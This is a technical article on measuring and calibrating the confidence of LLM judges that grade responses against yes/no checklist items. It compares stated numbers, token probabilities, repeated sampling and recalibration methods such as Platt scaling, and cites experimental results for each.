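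One objection is that a stated number is itself generated text. The model picks the digits of "95%" the same way it picks "yes", and it may write 95% because people often do. The number will be reliable only if training rewarded reliable numbers. The Brier score could do this, because a judge whose best estimate is 0.6 has an expected penalty of 0.24 if it states 0.6 and 0.36 if it states 0.95. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), such training moved many of Llama-3-8B's wrong answers from high to low stated confidence.

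Wagner and Abend concede that current models often state poorly calibrated probabilities. They attribute this to limits in the models' knowledge or reasoning, which better training can fix, rather than to a fault in asking for a number. That seems right as a goal for people who train models, but a developer with an existing judge still has to find out which of its two numbers is better.

### How sure, or how likely?

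Papers often use "confidence" for two different quantities. The verdict confidence, c, is the model's answer to "How sure are you of your verdict?" The yes probability, p, is its answer to a question such as "What is the probability that the response tells the user to see a doctor?"

If the judge answers the first request with "Yes, 0.8", p is 0.8. If it answers "No, 0.8", p is 0.2, because 0.8 is the judge's confidence that the criterion is not met. A developer who forgets to convert the "No" answers will rank the clearest violations among the most compliant responses. The second request needs no conversion. A reply of 0.8 means p = 0.8, and the software can derive both the verdict (yes) and the confidence (0.8) from it.

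Suppose the judge answers "Yes, 0.3". Taken literally, this means the yes has a 30% chance of being right, so p is 0.3 and the verdict should have been no. But the judge may be using the scale for strength of conviction, where 0 is a pure guess and 1 is certainty. A guess between two answers is right half the time, so 0.3 would then mean p = 0.5 + 0.3/2 = 0.65. A prompt can easily lead the judge to use the scale this way. For example, the prompt in *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) describes the bottom of the scale as "no confidence" and the top as "absolute certainty".

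"No, 0.3" is just as ambiguous. Let p be the probability that the criterion is met. Read literally, 0.3 is the probability that "no" is correct, so p is 0.7. If 0.3 is the strength of the judge's conviction, p is 0.35, and if the judge mistakenly gave p itself, p is 0.3. Whether the response passes depends on the reading.

This problem rarely comes up in the research these prompts come from, because most of it uses open questions or questions with four options. There, a confidence of 0.3 in the best answer makes sense, but on a checklist any confidence below 0.5 contradicts the verdict. Restricting the scale to 50–100 would rule out such answers, but it may make the confidence scores less informative. When Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the scale from 0 to 60, the confidence of all six models they tested became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and the numbers clustered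 even closer to the top. It is safer to ask for the probability that the criterion is met and let the software derive the verdict. A developer who also needs a written verdict should at least count the contradictions.

### The early experiments

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, gave an early version of the argument about words and claims. A model can express one claim in many ways, so each wording may have a low probability even if the model is almost certain of the claim. They trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, using its actual accuracy on each type of problem as the target. They then tested it on arithmetic questions with several correct answers, such as naming any prime below 208, and on multiplication and division.

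| Source of the confidence | Brier, several correct answers | Calibration error | Brier, multiply and divide | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number, after training | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Probability of the token True, after training | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| The same constant for every answer | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

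The calibration error here is like ECE but uses groups of equal size. The stated number was clearly best on questions with several correct answers, partly because a model that knows many primes below 208 spreads its probability over all of them, so the one it writes gets a low probability. A yes/no item has only one correct verdict, so this advantage doesn't carry over. The probability of True is closer to a judge's yes probability, and it also did badly on the questions with several correct answers. Lin and colleagues attribute this to overfitting in their set-up. On multiplication and division, both token-based methods beat the stated number, which had about the same Brier score as a constant prediction.

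Lin and colleagues had to train GPT-3 to do this. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that chat models could state useful numbers without any such training. They tested five models on trivia questions (TriviaQA), science exam questions (SciQ) and questions that tempt people into common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). These are the ECE figures for GPT-4:

| Source of GPT-4's confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
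|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 10 sampled answers that agree | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| One answer with a stated probability | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Four guesses, each with a stated probability | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

Across the five models and three datasets, a single stated number had a lower ECE than the sampled share in 12 of 15 cases, and the number stated for the best of four guesses did in 14. The improvement was mostly in calibration. GPT-4's stated numbers separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as its sampled shares did on TriviaQA and SciQ, and clearly better only on TruthfulQA. Llama-2-70B's stated numbers did this worse than its sampled shares on TriviaQA and SciQ.

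Tian and colleagues compared stated numbers with counted answers, not with the normalized yes probability, though later papers often cite the result as a win over log-probabilities. Log-probabilities weren't available for most of the models, so the experiment estimated the models' probabilities from ten samples per question. This adds noise and limits the estimates to steps of 0.1. A model that gives an answer a probability of 0.9 will return it ten times out of ten about 35% of the time, and so appear certain. Claude's default settings also left out the less probable tokens, which makes the samples agree more often than the full probabilities imply. Doubling the number of samples made no meaningful difference for GPT-3.5, so noise probably doesn't explain the whole advantage of stated numbers.

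Results since then have been mixed. Dai and Wang measured an ECE of 0.08 and an AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-5.2's stated confidence, averaged over three sets of knowledge, maths and misconception questions. *Not One Belief* (2026) tested question answering in conversations and found that stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.564, while the likelihood of the answer and the probability of True both scored about 0.85. The stated numbers were also too low, averaging 0.28 when 59% of the answers were right. After a user tried to persuade the model, the average fell to 0.10, but stated confidence then distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the likelihood did, scoring 0.729 against 0.630. Neither was therefore reliably better, even within one conversation. None of these experiments used rubric items.

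### A few round, high numbers

The main defect of stated confidence is that models mostly repeat a few values. On a scale of 0 to 100, each of the six main models Dai and Wang tested used its three most common values for 78% to 92% of its answers. GPT-5.2 stated 95 for 42% of its answers, and 85% of those were right. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 for 68% of its answers, and 79% of those were right.

Some of this reflects a habit of favoring round numbers rather than an assessment of the answer. Dai and Wang also asked for confidence on unusual scales such as 3 to 38, where only 7 of the 36 whole numbers are multiples of five. Between 58% and 68% of the answers were still multiples of five, and Qwen3-30B gave numbers well outside the scale in 21% of cases. This supports the reply to Wagner and Abend, but the numbers evidently carry some information, since every model's AUROC on the standard scale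 was at least 0.74.

The numbers small judges state may carry no usable signal. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) argues that when nearly every number is at the top of the scale, the problem is no longer calibration. A correction can lower every 100 to 80, but it can't recover which answers were more doubtful. The study used a minimal prompt and leaves open whether a richer one would produce a usable signal.

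Ties in stated confidence matter when a developer sets a threshold. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, had Qwen3-32B label film reviews as positive or negative, a two-way question like a checklist item. The model stated only eight different confidence values across 872 reviews, and gave 95% for more than half of the reviews. Setting aside the 205 least confident labels left the rest 97.9% accurate. A developer who wanted 98% had to set aside 345, because there was no cutoff in between.

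Ties can also distort the scores that researchers use to compare methods, such as the *area under the accuracy-rejection curve* (AUARC). Researchers compute it by rejecting the least confident answers step by step, recording the accuracy of the rest, and averaging that accuracy over all rejection rates. Suppose a judge gets 76 of 100 verdicts right and states 0.95 for all of them. The curve has only two points, 0.76 when nothing is rejected and, by convention, 1 when everything is. Joining them with a straight line gives an area of 0.88, but no threshold can achieve the accuracies between those points, because every verdict has the same confidence. Holding accuracy constant until the next real threshold gives 0.76, which is what random confidence would score on average. In the comparison by Merdjanovska and colleagues, switching from straight lines to steps moved the method of counting four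 repeated answers from first place to last out of five.

### Weighting the digits

Merdjanovska and colleagues' remedy is to look at the token probabilities of the stated number. When a judge writes "95", it also gives some probability to other digits. They replace each written digit with its expected value:

confidence = Σ 10d · P(tens digit = d) + Σ d · P(units digit = d),

where d runs from 0 to 9. Suppose the judge writes 95 for two responses. For a plain "see a doctor today", the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.98 and 8 with probability 0.02, which gives 89.8. If the units digit is certain to be 5, the total is 94.8. For the hedged advice about the stairs, the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.6, 8 with 0.3 and 7 with 0.1, which gives 85 and a total of 90. The tie is broken, and in the right direction.

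The result is approximate because the probabilities for the units digit depend on the tens digit the judge wrote, and they might have been different after a different digit, such as 8. As printed, the formula also covers only two digits, so "100" needs separate treatment. Without it, the 1 that begins "100" counts as 10. If the model's vocabulary has single tokens for numbers like "95", the developer can weight full numbers instead of separate digits.

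The table shows results for Qwen3-32B, averaged over four classification datasets with 2 to 10 classes. Cost is relative to asking for the label alone.

| Source of the confidence | AUARC | AUROC | ECE | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.713 | 0.661 | 0.235 | 1.7× |
| Stated number with weighted digits | 0.736 | 0.670 | 0.234 | 1.7× |
| Two guesses with stated numbers | 0.731 | 0.689 | 0.202 | 2.3× |
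| Probability of the label's token | 0.723 | 0.623 | 0.283 | 1.0× |

Weighting raised AUARC by 2.3 points and hardly changed ECE, which makes sense because it breaks ties but doesn't correct the tendency to state high numbers. On the film reviews, it turned 8 distinct values into 630, and reaching 98% accuracy required setting aside 28% of the labels, down from about 40%. Asking for two guesses was better on both AUROC and ECE.

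The remedy needs token probabilities, so developers can't use it through interfaces that return only text, where they depend most on stated numbers. Merdjanovska and colleagues couldn't test it on Claude 3.7 Sonnet for this reason. A developer who has token probabilities could instead read the probability of "yes" directly, which takes less compute. The weighted number did score better than the label's token probability on all three measures, but the test covered only one model, and only one of the four datasets had two classes.

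### Scale, order and distribution

The choice of scale makes a small difference. Dai and Wang measured how much of the information behind a model's answers its confidence retained on each scale, where 1 means all of it. All seven models they tested scored higher on a scale of 0 to 20 than on 0 to 100. GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama-3-8B from 0.71 to 0.79. All seven scored lowest on a scale of 0 to 5. *Reliable Decision Making via Calibration Oriented Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) had already found that Llama-3-8B did better with whole numbers from 0 to 10, or with words such as "likely", than with 0 to 100. But Merdjanovska and colleagues saw almost no change in AUARC when they switched to a scale of 0 to 9. A coarser scale also doesn't remove the ties, since it has fewer values to choose from.

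The wording of the request also affects the number. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) varied the scale and asked for a "probability", a "certainty" or a "confidence". Stated confidence was less stable under these changes (0.913 on the paper's robustness score) than under changes to the prompt that asked for the answer (0.986). A developer who uses a threshold should therefore choose it again after any edit to the confidence request.

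A developer can ask for the number before or after the verdict. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that a confidence stated before answering estimates whether the model will get the question right, while one stated afterwards estimates whether this particular answer is right. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, compared the two on factual, logical and mathematical questions, using GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models. Numbers stated afterwards were better in nearly all settings, though usually not by much. Asking in a separate turn may undo the benefit. On all three of Tian and colleagues' datasets, GPT-3.5 had a higher ECE when it stated its probability in a second turn than when it gave it along with the answer.

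Kale found the largest gains in maths, where working out the answer reveals how hard the problem is. A one-word verdict reveals little about difficulty, so a judge that answers a checklist item directly probably loses little by stating p before its verdict. Stating p first also means the judge has no written verdict to justify when it chooses p.

Another option is to ask for a probability for every possible answer, with the probabilities summing to 1, as Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) did in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1's ECE was 0.263 with a single number, 0.178 with two guesses and 0.136 with the full distribution, and its AUROC rose from 0.648 to 0.760. For a yes/no question, the probability of yes already determines the probability of no, so any benefit would have to come from making the judge consider the case for no.

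*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) argues against asking for the probabilities in one list, because a model can make them add up to 1 by simple arithmetic. It proposes asking about each answer separately, then normalizing. For the doctor item, the judge might put the probability that the response meets the criterion at 0.80 and, in a separate request, the probability that it doesn't at 0.40. These add up to 1.20, so the normalized probability is p = 0.80/1.20 = 0.67. The excess of 0.20 over 1 is also useful, because the paper finds that answers with more coherent probabilities are more often correct. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also asks about each of four options in turn, including those the model would not have chosen.

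Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested a variation on asking directly for p. The model read a short description of a scene and judged how likely a statement about it was. It gave either one estimate or five estimates with weights that summed to 1, which Jhang averaged. Asking for five estimates reduced the share of answers at exactly 0 or 100 in all 15 model set-ups, by 6.5 to 39 percentage points. But in most set-ups, the averaged probability also moved less than the single estimate, by up to 13.7 points, when a new sentence made the statement more or less likely. The data include no true probabilities, so the experiment can't show whether the less extreme numbers were better calibrated.

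## The case for asking repeatedly and counting the answers

You can also get a probability by asking the judge the same question several times and counting the answers. The share of runs that end in yes is the *sampling frequency*. *Calibrating the Confidence of Large Language Models by Eliciting Fidelity* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the straightforward substitute when a model's token probabilities are inaccessible. Counting needs only the written verdicts, so it works through any interface and with judges that write out their reasoning first. It also directly measures how consistently the judge gives the same verdict.

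### What the count estimates

Suppose the smaller judge, with a normalized yes probability of 0.60 for the advice about the stairs, answers immediately at a temperature of 1, which leaves the token probabilities unmodified. Over n runs that produce a valid yes or no, the share of yes then averages 0.60 and has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n),

which is about 0.22 for 5 runs, 0.15 for 10 and 0.05 for 100. The count is a noisy copy of the normalized yes probability.

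With only five runs, the noise is considerable. The majority verdict on this response would be "no" 32% of the time. If a second response had a yes probability of 0.80, five runs on each would rank the two in the wrong order 14% of the time and tie them 21% of the time.

With five runs, the confidence in the majority verdict can also only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1. These values are too high on average, because the majority is whichever answer happened to come up more often. They average 0.70 for the advice about the stairs, and would average 0.69 even for a judge that tossed a fair coin. The share of yes answers doesn't have this bias, so it is the better number to store.

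Counting has one advantage over normalizing even when the judge doesn't reason. If the judge starts a run with a longer sentence instead of a plain yes or no, the developer can let it finish and count its verdict, whereas with normalizing the developer has to assume what the verdict would have been.

The case for counting is stronger when the judge reasons first. Its overall chance of answering yes is then

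P(yes) = Σ P(r) · P(yes | r),

where the sum runs over every line of reasoning r that the judge might write. Suppose that in 60% of runs the judge reasons that "someone" must mean a doctor, after which it says yes with probability 0.99. In the other 40% it reasons that "may want to" is too weak, after which it says yes with probability 0.01. The overall chance of yes is again about 0.60, but the verdict token in any single run gives 0.99 or 0.01. Only repeated runs can show that the judge might have reasoned its way to the other answer.

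*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) likewise recommends measuring a model's average test score with next-token probabilities if the model answers directly, and with repeated runs if it reasons first. If the model's chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, using the probabilities removes two thirds of the variance in the average score compared with one run per question. By the same arithmetic, five runs per question remove 53%. A few runs are therefore nearly as good as the exact probabilities for estimating an average over many questions, but they are poor for making a decision about a single question.

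### The effect of temperature

The sampling temperature T shifts the share of yes just as it shifts a token probability. If yes and no are single tokens, the expected share is

p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)).

| Yes probability at temperature 1 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1 |

Lowering the temperature makes the judge look more certain without making its verdicts more accurate. Any variation that remains at temperature 0 comes from the software that runs the model, which may not be deterministic (*MoveBench*, 2026). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variance, because the result describes the model at the new temperature.

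A setting called top-p can have a similar effect. A top-p of 0.95 keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach 95%. If the software first applies a temperature of 0.7, a yes probability of 0.90 rises to 0.96, so the software discards "No" and every run returns yes. For a judge that reasons first, both settings affect every word of the reasoning, and no simple formula converts the share of yes answers at one temperature to the share at another. Counts are comparable only if the settings were the same.

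### Tests of calibration

The best-known early result in favour of counting comes from *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023). GPT-3.5 reasoned and then answered questions from five datasets, and the researchers compared the confidence it stated in a single run with the share of five runs, at temperature 0.7, that agreed on the answer.

| Questions | ECE, stated | ECE, share of 5 | AUROC, stated | AUROC, share of 5 |
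|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 0.101 | 0.063 | 0.548 | 0.927 |
| Professional law | 0.397 | 0.260 | 0.522 | 0.656 |
| Dates | 0.234 | 0.170 | 0.574 | 0.668 |
| Yes/no general knowledge | 0.220 | 0.233 | 0.598 | 0.608 |
| Business ethics | 0.300 | 0.207 | 0.560 | 0.790 |
| Average | 0.250 | 0.187 | 0.564 | 0.730 |

Counting was better on average, and much better at ranking maths answers. It made almost no difference on the yes/no questions, which are closest in form to a checklist item. One likely reason is that wrong answers to a maths problem can differ from run to run, so disagreement helps identify them, whereas all the runs that get a yes/no question wrong give the same answer.

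Xiong and colleagues also combined the two signals by weighting each answer by its stated confidence. If three runs say yes with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and two say no with 0.6 each, the plain share of yes is 0.60 and the weighted share is 2.6 / 3.8 = 0.68. On the yes/no questions, weighting reduced ECE from 0.233 to 0.159 and raised AUROC from 0.608 to 0.662. They attribute the improvement to the weighted share's finer gradations, since five runs allow only six different plain shares.

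Ishii, Inoue and colleagues (2025) tested more recent models in *Fine-grained Confidence Estimation for Spurious Correctness Detection in Large Language Models*. They asked 1,000 Japanese questions that require combining two or three facts, such as which of two directors won an Academy Award first. Each model had to give its answer and list the facts it relied on. They ran each question ten times, at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.95, and used the share of runs that contained a fact as the confidence in that fact. The table gives the ECE for these facts before and after temperature scaling, the one-parameter correction fitted on labelled answers.

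| Model | Share of 10 runs | Stated number | Share, after scaling | Stated, after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.096 | 0.322 | 0.128 | 0.109 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.172 | 0.297 | 0.139 | 0.125 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.190 | 0.316 | 0.145 | 0.137 |
| Phi-4 | 0.107 | 0.508 | 0.188 | 0.326 |

Without labels, counting was clearly better calibrated than the stated numbers for all four models. After the correction, the stated numbers were slightly better for three of them. Token probabilities, available for two models, had a lower ECE than counting for GPT-4.1-mini (0.095) but a higher one for GPT-4.1-nano (0.140).

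Each fact is a single claim that is either right or wrong, so it resembles a checklist item more than a whole answer does. But the models recalled these facts from memory, whereas a judge is given the response. A wrong year can also take many values, so counting has the same advantage here as it had in maths. Neither study used rubric items, although Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues took five samples per item in their work on student answers.

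Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing whether a count is just a noisy estimate of the token probability. They used four sets of multiple-choice questions and ten runs at temperature 1. For the open models Baichuan2-13B and LLaMA2-7B, the count had a higher ECE than the token probability in all eight comparisons, for example 0.121 against 0.064 and 0.329 against 0.161 on school science questions. Noise and the upward bias of the majority share probably explain part of the gap. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the count did better than the model's stated number in only three of eight comparisons.

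Kim and Kang (2026) point out in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* that Xiong and colleagues and Tian and colleagues reached opposite conclusions about counting and stated confidence. One difference is that in the main comparison by Xiong and colleagues, the model reasoned before each answer, so its runs could diverge more. Kim and Kang also show that such comparisons are fragile. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the prompt they used when reading the answer's token probability. This reversed which of the two scores had the lower ECE in 8 of 20 settings. A count depends on the same token probabilities, so it is presumably just as sensitive to the prompt.

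### When a judge repeats its mistakes

The main objection to counting is that a judge can be consistently wrong. More runs bring the share of yes answers closer to the judge's own probability of saying yes, but they don't bring that probability closer to the truth. Suppose the rule's owner has decided that "you may want to have someone take a look at it" is not enough, and the judge says yes to it 97% of the time. A hundred runs will give a share close to 0.97, with a standard error of 0.02, which is a precise estimate of how often the judge is wrong about this response. A majority vote makes this worse, because it discards the few correct answers.

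Ishii and colleagues examined 90 wrong facts that appeared in all ten runs. About half (49%) were numbers or dates close to the right one, such as 1873 for 1871. In 38%, the model mixed up similar people, companies or places, and in another 10%, it copied a detail from the question into its evidence. A judge could make a similar mistake by attributing the checklist item's wording to the response.

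Recent judges answer yes/no criteria so consistently that counting repeated answers often reveals little. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, Claude Opus 4.5 judged 510 rubric items five times each and was unanimous on 99.2% of them. The share of yes answers was therefore exactly 0 or 1 for all but about four items, which makes it little use for ranking them. A unanimous yes also does not establish that an item's yes probability is high, because a judge with a yes probability of 0.55 would still say yes five times out of five in 5% of cases.

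In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) ran the test closest to compliance checking. Four judges answered yes/no questions about whether 320 performance reviews and career statements followed their instructions, such as "Does the response demonstrate empathy?" Each judge wrote a justification before its verdict and evaluated every text 90 times. Average agreement between runs was above 99% for both objective and subjective criteria. But the judges ran at temperature 0, so this agreement is weak evidence of how close the calls were. For models with 8 billion parameters, agreement fell as low as 88.6% on some items that combined several conditions, which is a reason to split such items.

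The justifications varied much more than the verdicts. When judges were asked whether a review had at most 200 words, the most common word count appeared in only 19% of a judge's runs on average. A judge might report 185 words in one run and 192 in another, and answer yes both times. Both numbers are under the limit, so the verdict may still be right, and Shergadwala measured stability rather than correctness. But the judge clearly hadn't counted the words, so its consistent verdict is no evidence that the review met the limit. Shergadwala recommends checking such limits with ordinary code.

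Agreement with people is lower than agreement between repeated runs. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the judge's yes/no verdicts matched those of human annotators on 89.3% of 664 rubric items. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) reports agreement between judges and people of 0.72 to 0.76 on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for met and unmet items. On the same measure, agreement between repeated runs in *SWE Atlas* was 0.992. These figures come from different judges and tasks, so they give only a rough idea of the gap. Because repeatability and agreement with people can differ, *MoveBench* and *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) evaluate them separately.

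A verdict that changes between runs is more informative than one that stays the same. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports running Jev, a model that returns probabilities without writing text, five times on student chemistry answers. The verdict changed at least once on 2.9% of the items, all of which had an average yes probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Items whose verdicts change are therefore good candidates for human review, though a verdict that stays the same may still be wrong.

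### Varying the prompt or the model

One reply to the objection is to vary the wording of the question between runs, which can expose a misreading that depends on the wording. Xiong and colleagues tested this by paraphrasing each question. On the yes/no questions, paraphrasing reduced ECE from 0.233 to 0.161 but left AUROC almost unchanged (0.613 against 0.608). On school maths, it increased ECE from 0.063 to 0.352. Xiong and colleagues also added misleading hints such as "I think the answer should be ...", on the theory that a model changes its answer more readily when it is unsure. On the yes/no questions, the hints had little effect on either measure.

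Paraphrasing a checklist item can also change the criterion. A response that advises calling an emergency line meets "Does the response advise the user to seek medical care?" but arguably not "Does the response advise the user to see a doctor?" If the verdicts differ, the judge may have answered two different questions correctly. Asking the reversed question and averaging the results varies the wording in a more controlled way.

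If different wordings do express the same criterion, extra runs are better spent on new wordings than on repeats. Suppose a developer uses W wordings and runs each K times. The variance of the average is then

(variance between wordings) / W + (variance between runs) / (W × K).

For a fixed total of W × K runs, the second term stays the same, while the first shrinks as W grows.

The developer can also vary the model, and different models disagree far more than repeated runs of one model do. *SWE Atlas* measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.983 between runs of Opus 4.5, but 0.746 between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6, and 0.837 between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. In *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025), six judges made about 14,500 yes/no judgments, with an average kappa of 0.439 between pairs of judges. That figure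 may exaggerate the disagreement, because the answers were very unevenly split between yes and no, which can make kappa low even when nearly all verdicts match. On one of Shergadwala's items, for example, agreement was 99.8% but kappa was 0.523.

Using several models as judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If the errors of m equally good judges have a correlation of ρ with each other, the judges are equivalent to m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, five judges are equivalent to 1.7, and adding more never brings the total to 2. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats error correlation, and the gain from combining judges, as part of a judge's reliability. Measuring that correlation requires reference labels, so a developer can't tell from the votes alone whether five judges agree because they are right or because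 they share a misreading.

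## The case for fitting the probability to labelled answers

Token probabilities, stated numbers and counts of repeated runs all come from the judge and have not been checked against correct answers. On one view, they are therefore only scores, and a developer must fit them to labelled answers from the same checklist to turn them into probabilities. Suppose a judge gives 100 labelled responses a yes probability of 0.99 on one checklist item, and 86 of them meet the criterion. The next time the judge returns 0.99 for that item, the developer should report 0.86.

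Researchers call this *recalibration*. It works on any kind of score and doesn't change the judge. But few labelled responses share exactly the same score, so the developer needs a rule that turns every possible score into a probability.

### Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression

*Temperature scaling* multiplies the log-odds of every score by the same number. The log-odds of 0.99 are ln 99, or 4.60. Multiplying by 0.4 gives 1.84, which the logistic function converts back to a probability of 0.86. The same multiplier changes 0.90 to 0.71 and 0.60 to 0.54, and leaves 0.50 unchanged.

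To find the multiplier, the software minimizes the *log loss* on the labelled responses. Log loss is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability that the score gave to the actual outcome. For the 100 responses above, the log loss is 0.65 if the developer reports 0.99 for every response and 0.40 with 0.86, the single probability that minimizes it. With a one-token verdict, multiplying the log-odds by 0.4 has the same effect as raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 2.5, hence the name.

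A developer can fit this correction even if the interface hides token probabilities, as Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*. Some interfaces let the user add a constant to the score of a chosen token. If a judge always writes the more probable of two answers, subtracting 2.2 (the log-odds of 0.9) from the score for Yes makes it write Yes only when its original probability of Yes is at least 0.9. One such query per labelled question, each with a random threshold, recovered over 98% of the improvement from ordinary temperature scaling. Each fit used 1,024 labelled questions. The questions came from a yes/no reading test (BoolQ) and a set of exam questions (MMLU), so the paper did not test the method on rubric items.

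Temperature scaling treats yes and no symmetrically, but a judge may pass many violations and still be right nearly every time it says no. *Platt scaling* handles this by adding a constant:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b.

This is logistic regression with the judge's log-odds as the only input. Suppose 86% of the responses with a score of 0.99 meet the criterion, and 2% of those with a score of 0.01 do. Setting a to 0.62 and b to −1.04 matches both figures, whereas temperature scaling with a multiplier of 0.4 matches the first but turns 0.01 into 0.14. Platt scaling can also change verdicts. With these values, a score of 0.50 becomes 0.26, and a response needs a score of about 0.84 to reach a corrected probability of 0.5.

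*Isotonic regression* uses no formula and assumes only that a higher score should never get a lower probability. The software sorts the labelled responses by score, finds the share that meets the criterion at each score, and averages neighbouring shares that are in the wrong order. Suppose equal numbers of responses have scores of 0.60, 0.90, 0.97 and 0.99, and the shares are 0.40, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.90. The two middle shares are in the wrong order, so both become 0.65.

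This flexibility makes it easy to fit noise. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) compared the methods on the combined scores of several judges and found Platt scaling the most robust default. Isotonic regression had an almost perfect log loss of 0.001, but only because the combined scores took so few distinct values that it memorized the mapping. Stated confidence and small counts also take few distinct values, so Platt scaling is probably the better starting point for them too.

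### What the fit does to the ranking

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive multiplier keep the responses in the same order by p, because a higher score still gets a higher probability. The AUROC for separating met from not met therefore doesn't change. A developer who reviews only the lowest-scoring 5% of responses will review the same ones after the correction.

Isotonic regression also never reverses the order of two responses, but it can create ties, as it did for 0.90 and 0.97 in the example. It can also squeeze the scores together. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used it to align the ratings of three strict judges with 300 scores from an expert panel. The correction raised all the ratings, but the scale still ended at 5, so the corrected ratings covered a narrower range.

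But the order of verdicts by confidence can change. Before the Platt correction above, a yes with a score of 0.99 and a no with a score of 0.01 both had a confidence of 0.99. Afterwards, the yes has a confidence of 0.86 and the no has 0.98. A developer who rechecks the least confident verdicts would now start with the yeses, where most of the errors are. Correcting each item separately also changes the order across items. A 0.99 on the doctor item might become 0.86 while a 0.95 on an easier item becomes 0.97.

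### What separate corrections cost in labels

A single correction is unlikely to suit every item, which is a good reason to correct each one separately. The largest grader in OpenAI's work on rule-based rewards was much more accurate on some criteria than on others.

But a checklist with 20 items and 100 labels per item requires 2,000 labels. An observed share of 0.86 has a standard error of 0.035 with 100 labels at the same score, and 0.078 with 20. Rare violations make the problem worse, because if 95% of responses comply, 100 randomly chosen responses include only about five violations. Choosing responses by score doesn't change the share that meets the criterion at each score, so the developer can label extra low-scoring responses to find more violations.

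Fitting to a very small set of labels may not help. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) fitted a separate linear correction for each rubric and found no reliable benefit with fewer than about 40 human-labelled items. Using the same items as examples in the judge's prompt helped more. For ratings from 1 to 5, *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that a simple linear correction was the better choice with 100 labels, but a flexible neural network was better on every measure with 1,500.

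A natural compromise is to use the same a for all items and fit only b separately for each item. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) lists fitting one correction across different rubrics as an open problem.

Good calibration results mean little if the judge's own verdicts replace human labels as the target. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a separate logistic regression for each criterion reached an ECE of only 0.007 on a set of search tasks, measured against the judge's own answers. This figure measures how well the regression predicted the judge, not whether the judge was right.

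### When the share of met criteria changes

A correction also depends on how often the labelled responses met the criterion. Suppose 77% of them did, and the developer then uses the judge on a new assistant that meets the criterion only 30% of the time. If the judge's scores for met responses are distributed as before, and so are its scores for unmet ones, only the constant b has to change. The developer adds

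ln(new odds / old odds) = ln((0.30 / 0.70) / (0.77 / 0.23)) = −2.06

to the corrected log-odds. A corrected probability of 0.86 then becomes 0.44. The same shift explains why the yes verdicts of the judge in the first section were right less often for an assistant that met fewer items.

Estimating the new share takes far fewer labels than fitting a new correction. With 100 random labels, an estimate of 30% has a standard error of about 4.6 points. If the judge's error rates are known, the developer can estimate the share without new labels. The judge in the earlier example answers yes for 90% of met items and 40% of unmet ones. If it answers yes for 55% of the new responses, the share of met items is (0.55 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.30.

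This fails if the new assistant's violations are harder to spot than the old assistant's. The judge will then score them higher than before, and the developer will need new labels to measure how much higher.

### Fitting to the judge's internal activations

Recalibration can't separate two responses with the same score, but a *probe* can, because it uses more information from the judge. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations or hidden states. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a fitted weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies the logistic function. This is similar to Platt scaling, but with thousands of inputs instead of one. Unlike Platt scaling, a probe can change the ranking of responses, but it can also overfit more easily.

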